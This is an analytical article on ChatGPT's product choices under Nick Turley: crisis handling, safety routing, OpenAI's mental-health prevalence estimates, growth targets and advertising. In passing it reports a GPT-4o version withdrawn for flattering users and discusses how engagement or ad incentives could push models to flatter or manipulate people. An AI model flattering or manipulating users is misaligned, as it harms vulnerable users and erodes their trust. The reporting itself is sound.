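Turley's test for ChatGPT is whether OpenAI's staff could recommend it "unequivocally and with confidence" to a family member who was struggling, perhaps after a breakup. In its 4 August post, OpenAI set nearly the same test, asking whether it would feel reassured if someone its staff love turned to ChatGPT for support. Heath suggested that, by Turley's own account, ChatGPT hadn't passed yet. Turley wouldn't quite concede this, though he had just said the work would continue until ChatGPT passed.

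Turley says that having ChatGPT refuse to give life advice or talk to people in distress would be "the easy way out". Some people have no one else to talk to, and he thinks a good sparring partner could do them enormous good. He wants to feel comfortable telling people to use ChatGPT more when they are struggling. Sherwood News took this as a sign that OpenAI was embracing users' relationships with ChatGPT rather than avoiding them.

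Turley is right that refusal can do harm. A person who finally confides in something and gets a stock apology may not try again, and a hotline number is easy to ignore. The need is real, but ChatGPT could still meet it badly. The family-member test is also easier than it sounds, because a relative of somebody at OpenAI has at least one person who might notice if the conversations went wrong, and the people Turley most wants to help have nobody like that.

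Turley's advice to double-check ChatGPT's answers has a similar gap. It works well enough for questions about a contract, but it's not much use to someone in the middle of a delusion, who may be unable to judge what needs checking. When Heath suggested that roughly one in ten GPT-5 responses could contain a hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as fact, Turley said OpenAI would keep giving this advice until ChatGPT was provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain. He expected people to treat it as a second opinion until then. He hoped to drop the advice eventually, because he wants people to be able to use ChatGPT for medical and legal questions, but he wouldn't commit to doing so within a year.

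### Reminders, personalities and the safety router

Turley says he spent quite a bit of time setting out OpenAI's philosophy in the 4 August post. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT succeeds if people do what they came to do, though the company also tracks whether they return. The post introduced a pop-up for long sessions that asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The post gives no data on whether anyone takes the break. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would soon help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of simply answering them. The company had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for conversations about distress.

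OpenAI introduced the first four selectable personalities with GPT-5, including Turley's favorite, Robot, which he admits is too cold for many people. By January 2026 users could also adjust warmth and enthusiasm directly.

Safety routing was a much stronger measure. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that, whichever model the user had picked, it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Turley confirmed on X on 27 September that testing had begun (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Routing happens message by message. If a message touches on a "sensitive and emotional" topic, ChatGPT may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. Turley compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models, and said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

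Paying users were furious. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had acted. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* says that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. Users were still angry when OpenAI later invited questions on Reddit. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, and The Decoder found that the biggest grievance was the router, which apparently activated even when users vented about something minor.

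The case for routing is strong if GPT-4o was worse at handling a crisis, since a person in crisis is poorly placed to pick the right model from a menu. But the router's scope grew. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first described it as a safeguard for "acute distress", and "sensitive and emotional topics" cover much of ordinary life. OpenAI should also have disclosed the routing more clearly. Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would start displaying which model was answering. Telling users only when they ask is a poor substitute, particularly for people who had just fought to get a model back.

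### The trial with MIT

The best evidence on heavy use comes from OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab, which predates all of these measures. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode and 1,743 from its heaviest users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, so the sample may not be representative. The researchers also used software to scan more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, without any human reading them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of that content.

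The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but only 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose, making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

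Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that people who spent more time with ChatGPT during a month-long study were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels. The link was modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socializing, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

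This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Those who socialized less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, so isolation may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Adjusting for people's starting scores helps with that, but it can't account for events during the month. For example, a breakup in week two might lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT for longer and to become lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the season caused the changes they saw across all participants.

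The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. It found no significant evidence that a more engaging personality changed how users behaved, which is mildly reassuring about warm chatbots. But participants were paid to talk to an assigned voice for a month, which is very different from choosing GPT-4o and confiding in it for a year.

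### How many people are affected

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of what share of users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
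| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. They are also less precise than they look, because rare conditions are hard to count. In a hypothetical example, 500 users in a million show a sign, and a detector catches 450 of them but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the rest. It would flag about 950 people, nearly twice the true number, and more than half would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The figures could also be too low if the detector missed more cases.

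Even so, ChatGPT has so many users that a problem affecting one or two in a thousand is a very large one, and it would barely change average satisfaction figures.

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5. Clinicians compared the updated model's replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. They found 42% fewer undesirable replies when users showed signs of emotional reliance, 39% fewer in mental health conversations and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm or suicide. These results support the decision to route such messages away from GPT-4o, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. On a deliberately hard automated test about emotional reliance, only 50% of replies from the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards, compared with 97% after the update.

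Even if ChatGPT meets the standards, they may not be the right ones. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who prefers ChatGPT to real people, ChatGPT makes a case for human company, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer's columnist saw this question as asking for a compliment and doubted that it was the way to reduce someone's dependence. Outside testers had found that GPT-5 was weak at recognizing risks that only become clear over time. OpenAI has since worked on this, but the work covers self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

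## Growth targets, subscriptions and advertising

In August 2025 Turley told Heath that OpenAI had no "particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend" in ChatGPT. He described a simple business model in which the product is free and people who like it subscribe. He contrasted this with social media, where he thinks the business model conflicts with doing right by users. Within two months he was circulating a growth target, and within six months ChatGPT had ads.

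The claim makes most sense for a flat monthly fee. A subscriber pays $20 a month whether they use ChatGPT for ten minutes or a hundred hours, but heavy use takes far more computing. OpenAI was also short of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Turley told BG2Pod that GPUs are "zero sum", so idle chatting takes capacity away from something else. OpenAI needed people to value ChatGPT enough to keep paying, which doesn't require them to spend hours on it.

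### Where the $20 came from

Turley calls ChatGPT's subscription model "sort of accidental". OpenAI introduced it because the service kept failing in its first months and a fee seemed the fairest way to decide whom to turn away, not because subscriptions create good incentives. Once ChatGPT was stable, the company could have made it free again. But by then it had GPT-4, which it lacked the capacity to run for everyone, so it kept the paid plan and offered GPT-4 through it.

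He set the price in a similar hurry. In a passage of the Rachitsky interview that Willison quotes, Turley recalls a "kind of panic attack" about launching subscriptions while the site was going down all the time. He posted a Google Form to Discord, a group chat service, with "the four questions you're supposed to ask". Rachitsky identifies this as a Van Westendorp survey, which asks each person at what price a product would be:

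- so cheap that they would doubt its quality
- a bargain
- starting to get expensive, though they might still buy it
- too expensive to consider

Researchers then count how many people would give each answer at each price. In a common version of the method, the acceptable range starts where as many people find the price too cheap to trust as think it's getting expensive. It ends where as many find the price too expensive to consider as call it a bargain. In an invented example with 100 respondents, the range starts at $12, which 20 people find too cheap to trust and 20 think is getting expensive. It ends at $28, which 25 find too expensive to consider and 25 call a bargain. A seller who wants a single price can choose the one that equal numbers reject as too cheap and as too expensive, which might be $19 here.

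The survey is quick, but it measures what people think of a price, not whether they would pay it, and the Discord users were probably more enthusiastic about ChatGPT than most people. It was also a slightly odd choice, since it finds a price that people will accept and OpenAI wanted to deter some of them. Turley says the team debated charging slightly more than $20. Because so many other companies copied the price, he wonders whether he managed to "erase a bunch of market cap".

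Subscriptions then did better than he expected. He told Heath that the newest users were bringing in at least as much money as earlier ones, whereas later customers of a maturing product usually bring in less. ChatGPT also had 5 million paying business users, up from 3 million a couple of months earlier. According to Turley, revenue and retention also rose when OpenAI made GPT-4o free, after limiting GPT-4 to paying users.

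### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four people with access to the company's Slack, report that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". In their paraphrase, he also said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

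This doesn't literally contradict what he had told Heath, because time spent, daily use and long-term retention can change independently. People open a weather app every day for a few seconds. They may play a video game for forty hours in a month and then quit, or use the same tax software one week a year for a decade.

If 700 people each used ChatGPT on three days a week, it would average 300 users a day. OpenAI could increase that by 5%, to 315, by attracting 35 more people with the same habits or by getting the original 700 to come 3.15 days a week on average. If the average daily session also shrank from ten minutes to eight, total time would fall even though the company met its goal.

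So Turley could pursue more daily users and still truthfully say that he wasn't maximizing time spent. But his August argument was reassuring because it implied that OpenAI had no reason to pull people back when they would be better off elsewhere, and a daily target gives a product team that reason. The count doesn't show whether growth comes from new users or from existing users returning more often. The deadline was also less than three months away, so three-month retention, the measure he prefers, couldn't show by then whether new users had stayed.

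OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that it watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is surely true of most users, since people soon abandon a tool that doesn't work. But Krueger, the former policy researcher, said that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks." In a recent example at OpenAI, users were more likely to return daily to HH, the version of GPT-4o that it later withdrew for flattery, than to the alternatives.

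The complaint about the safer model is more worrying than the 5%. It suggests that Turley thought the more careful model had reduced usage and felt pressure to win that usage back. In the same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Still, a model can be made less cold without making it flatter users, and the reported wording doesn't show Turley asking anyone to weaken a safeguard. An October update to GPT-5 also did much better on OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, so the company was pursuing both usage and safety.

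### Altman's code red

On 2 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that he directed the company's resources to ChatGPT's core functions and postponed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a feature that prepares updates before the user asks. Google had a strong new model, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had publicly switched to Google's Gemini. The Information wrote that the success of the effort could depend on Turley.

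Turley described the code red as a tool for focus that gives people permission to drop their own projects. The work covered reliability, speed, personalization and how it felt to talk to the model. Simo, who then oversaw ChatGPT, said the code red affected only the ChatGPT and product research teams, not Altman's long-term research groups (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*).

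Postponing ads to fix the product fits Turley's view that revenue follows from a good product, but the postponement was short. OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026 and started showing them on 9 February, while the code red was still in force. The code red ended only when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, shortly before Turley spoke to BG2Pod in March.

### From an open door to 89 countries

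Turley told Heath in August 2025 that, on advertising, he was "humble enough not to rule it out categorically", and that he could imagine ads in a market where people weren't willing to pay. But he said ads would have to preserve what he thought made ChatGPT magical, which was that it gives each user the answer that suits them best, with "no other stakeholder in the middle". He said ads that did so would be "a novel concept", and that ChatGPT might not be the right product for ads.

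Simo, not Turley, signed the announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The first ads were for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Turley gave BG2Pod a broader reason for ads, saying they would let OpenAI offer its best tools to everyone, including people in countries where few use credit cards to buy subscriptions. Americans can and do pay for software, but ads shown to them may well help pay for free users elsewhere. Fortune, citing a Financial Times report, put expected ad revenue for 2026 in the "low billions" of dollars.

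By 31 August, ChatGPT ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, they were available in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers in late August.

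A billion dollars a year is still less than a dollar per weekly user, while each Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. Simo told Heath that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever".

### How the ads work

Users on the free and Go plans may see a labeled ad below a reply. OpenAI is also testing multi-picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, a format it introduced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

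To choose an ad, the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for ads that match. A language model trained for this purpose also interprets the conversation and picks out candidate ads, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains. The ads then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the ranking takes into account relevance and advertisers' bids.

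All of this runs separately from the model that writes the reply. Simo says that model has no information about an ad unless the user asks about it. Its answer should then be neutral, and might be that the advertised product isn't very good.

OpenAI says ads never influence answers and advertisers can't read people's chats. It doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Users can stop it from using their past chats to choose ads. They can avoid ads altogether by paying for Plus, or by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation, on the free plan.

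These safeguards meet a narrow version of Turley's condition. An advertiser can't buy a better review from ChatGPT, and keeping the ad out of the chat model's input makes that promise more credible than a policy alone would. But someone who asks for help choosing a hotel now sees a hotel's paid suggestion right below the answer, so the other stakeholder is still part of the conversation.

The separation also wouldn't help if OpenAI began choosing between new versions of the chat model by how much ad revenue each produced. This could favor versions whose answers raise ad revenue even if the model had no information about the ads, just as HH flattered people without being instructed to. OpenAI's pledge to optimize answers for helpfulness rules out choosing versions this way, but outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps the pledge.

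Some of the terms have already changed. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said in February that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would come first. It did not mention bids. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) pointed out at the time that the company had reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models". He thought the first ads looked harmless enough, much as Google's and Facebook's once had.

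The protection for sensitive topics also has a gap, because it applies to conversations and doesn't exclude whole industries. WeightWatchers is an advertiser, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's cost per new customer was 15.3% lower than its benchmark for paid search. The safeguard therefore depends on OpenAI recognizing sensitive conversations, which may be difficult when a person with an eating disorder asks only for low-calorie recipes.

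### What ads do to the incentive

In August 2025, an extra conversation on a free account mostly cost OpenAI money, unless it helped persuade the user to subscribe. Now it is also a chance to sell an ad, because ChatGPT can show ads only while someone is using it. One of OpenAI's advertising principles is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is a promise to resist an incentive that Turley had said did not exist. He was largely right about time spent when he said it, but his argument no longer holds for people who see ads.

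CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that labels can't solve this problem because a developer will optimize for its main source of revenue. Ads aren't OpenAI's main source, so the argument has limited force for now, but it gets stronger as their share of revenue grows. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), a security expert and a data scientist go further and predict that AI companies will profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers. OpenAI currently places ads outside the reply, which is a reasonable defense against the crudest form of such manipulation.

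In March, OpenAI reported that early results showed no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, though it gave no figures. Turley added that the most common question to customer support about ads was how to run one, not how to turn them off. That mainly shows that businesses want to advertise, since a user who dislikes an ad can hide it in two taps and has little reason to write to support.

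### A cut of purchases

In August 2025 Turley was more enthusiastic about commissions than about ads. ChatGPT would recommend a product independently, and OpenAI would take a cut if the user then bought it in ChatGPT. He compared this to Wirecutter, the product review site. OpenAI was exploring the idea with merchants, but he had told his team to make shopping useful before trying to make it a business.

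Heath asked whether keeping this revenue from influencing the recommendations was a red line. Turley said it "would be very important to preserve" their independence, and that his biggest worry was that users might not understand it even if it was real. Users would have some reason to doubt it, because even if every merchant paid the same rate, OpenAI would earn money when ChatGPT suggested a new washing machine but not when it explained how to fix the old one.

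By March 2026 Turley was emphasizing discovery, which meant helping people find the right product. He said that people want to see and compare things when they shop, and that ChatGPT was still giving them too much text. He called discovery the "most promising focus area to date".

### His plans in March 2026

In the BG2Pod interview, two months before he moved to enterprise products, Turley was asked to divide 100 points among the numbers he watches. He gave all 100 points to long-term retention, though he also said that no single measure was enough.

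A retention curve shows what share of the people who joined at the same time are still active after each month. It normally falls and then flattens. ChatGPT's curve "smiles", turning up again as people who had left come back. The interviewer had outside data with the same shape. Turley thinks people need months to work out what they can delegate. Web search gave them a reason to come every day, and personalization made the answers more relevant. Use once dropped on weekends and in the summer, when people were off work, but most of it is now on phones and much of it is personal.

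This is better evidence of usefulness than a daily count. Someone who stays away for three months and then returns probably isn't dependent on ChatGPT. But like the count of weekly users, the curve shows little about the small group who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day.

Turley also expected prices to change a great deal. Newer models can spend more computing on a problem to get a better answer, and some customers want as much of it as possible. He compared an unlimited plan to unlimited electricity, which no utility sells. Charging by use would match the price to the cost, but it would also weaken his August argument in a second way, because OpenAI would earn more from heavy use, which costs it money under a flat fee.

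Turley's larger ambition was an assistant that acts without a prompt, because most people are busy and don't know what to ask for. Pulse was a first step, but it could only supply information. He wanted ChatGPT to detect that you had landed and call a cab, or detect a drop in a business metric and run the analysis before you got to your desk. It might help you get fit over months, drawing up a plan and signing you up for classes. He thought general-purpose agents were close but wouldn't give a date.

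An assistant like that would make these usage figures harder to interpret. If it calls the cab while your phone is in your pocket, it has helped you without you opening the app. But if it sends a message that draws you back, you count as a daily user on a day when you hadn't planned to open the app. OpenAI will have to decide how often it sends those messages, and a target for daily users would be a reason to send more.
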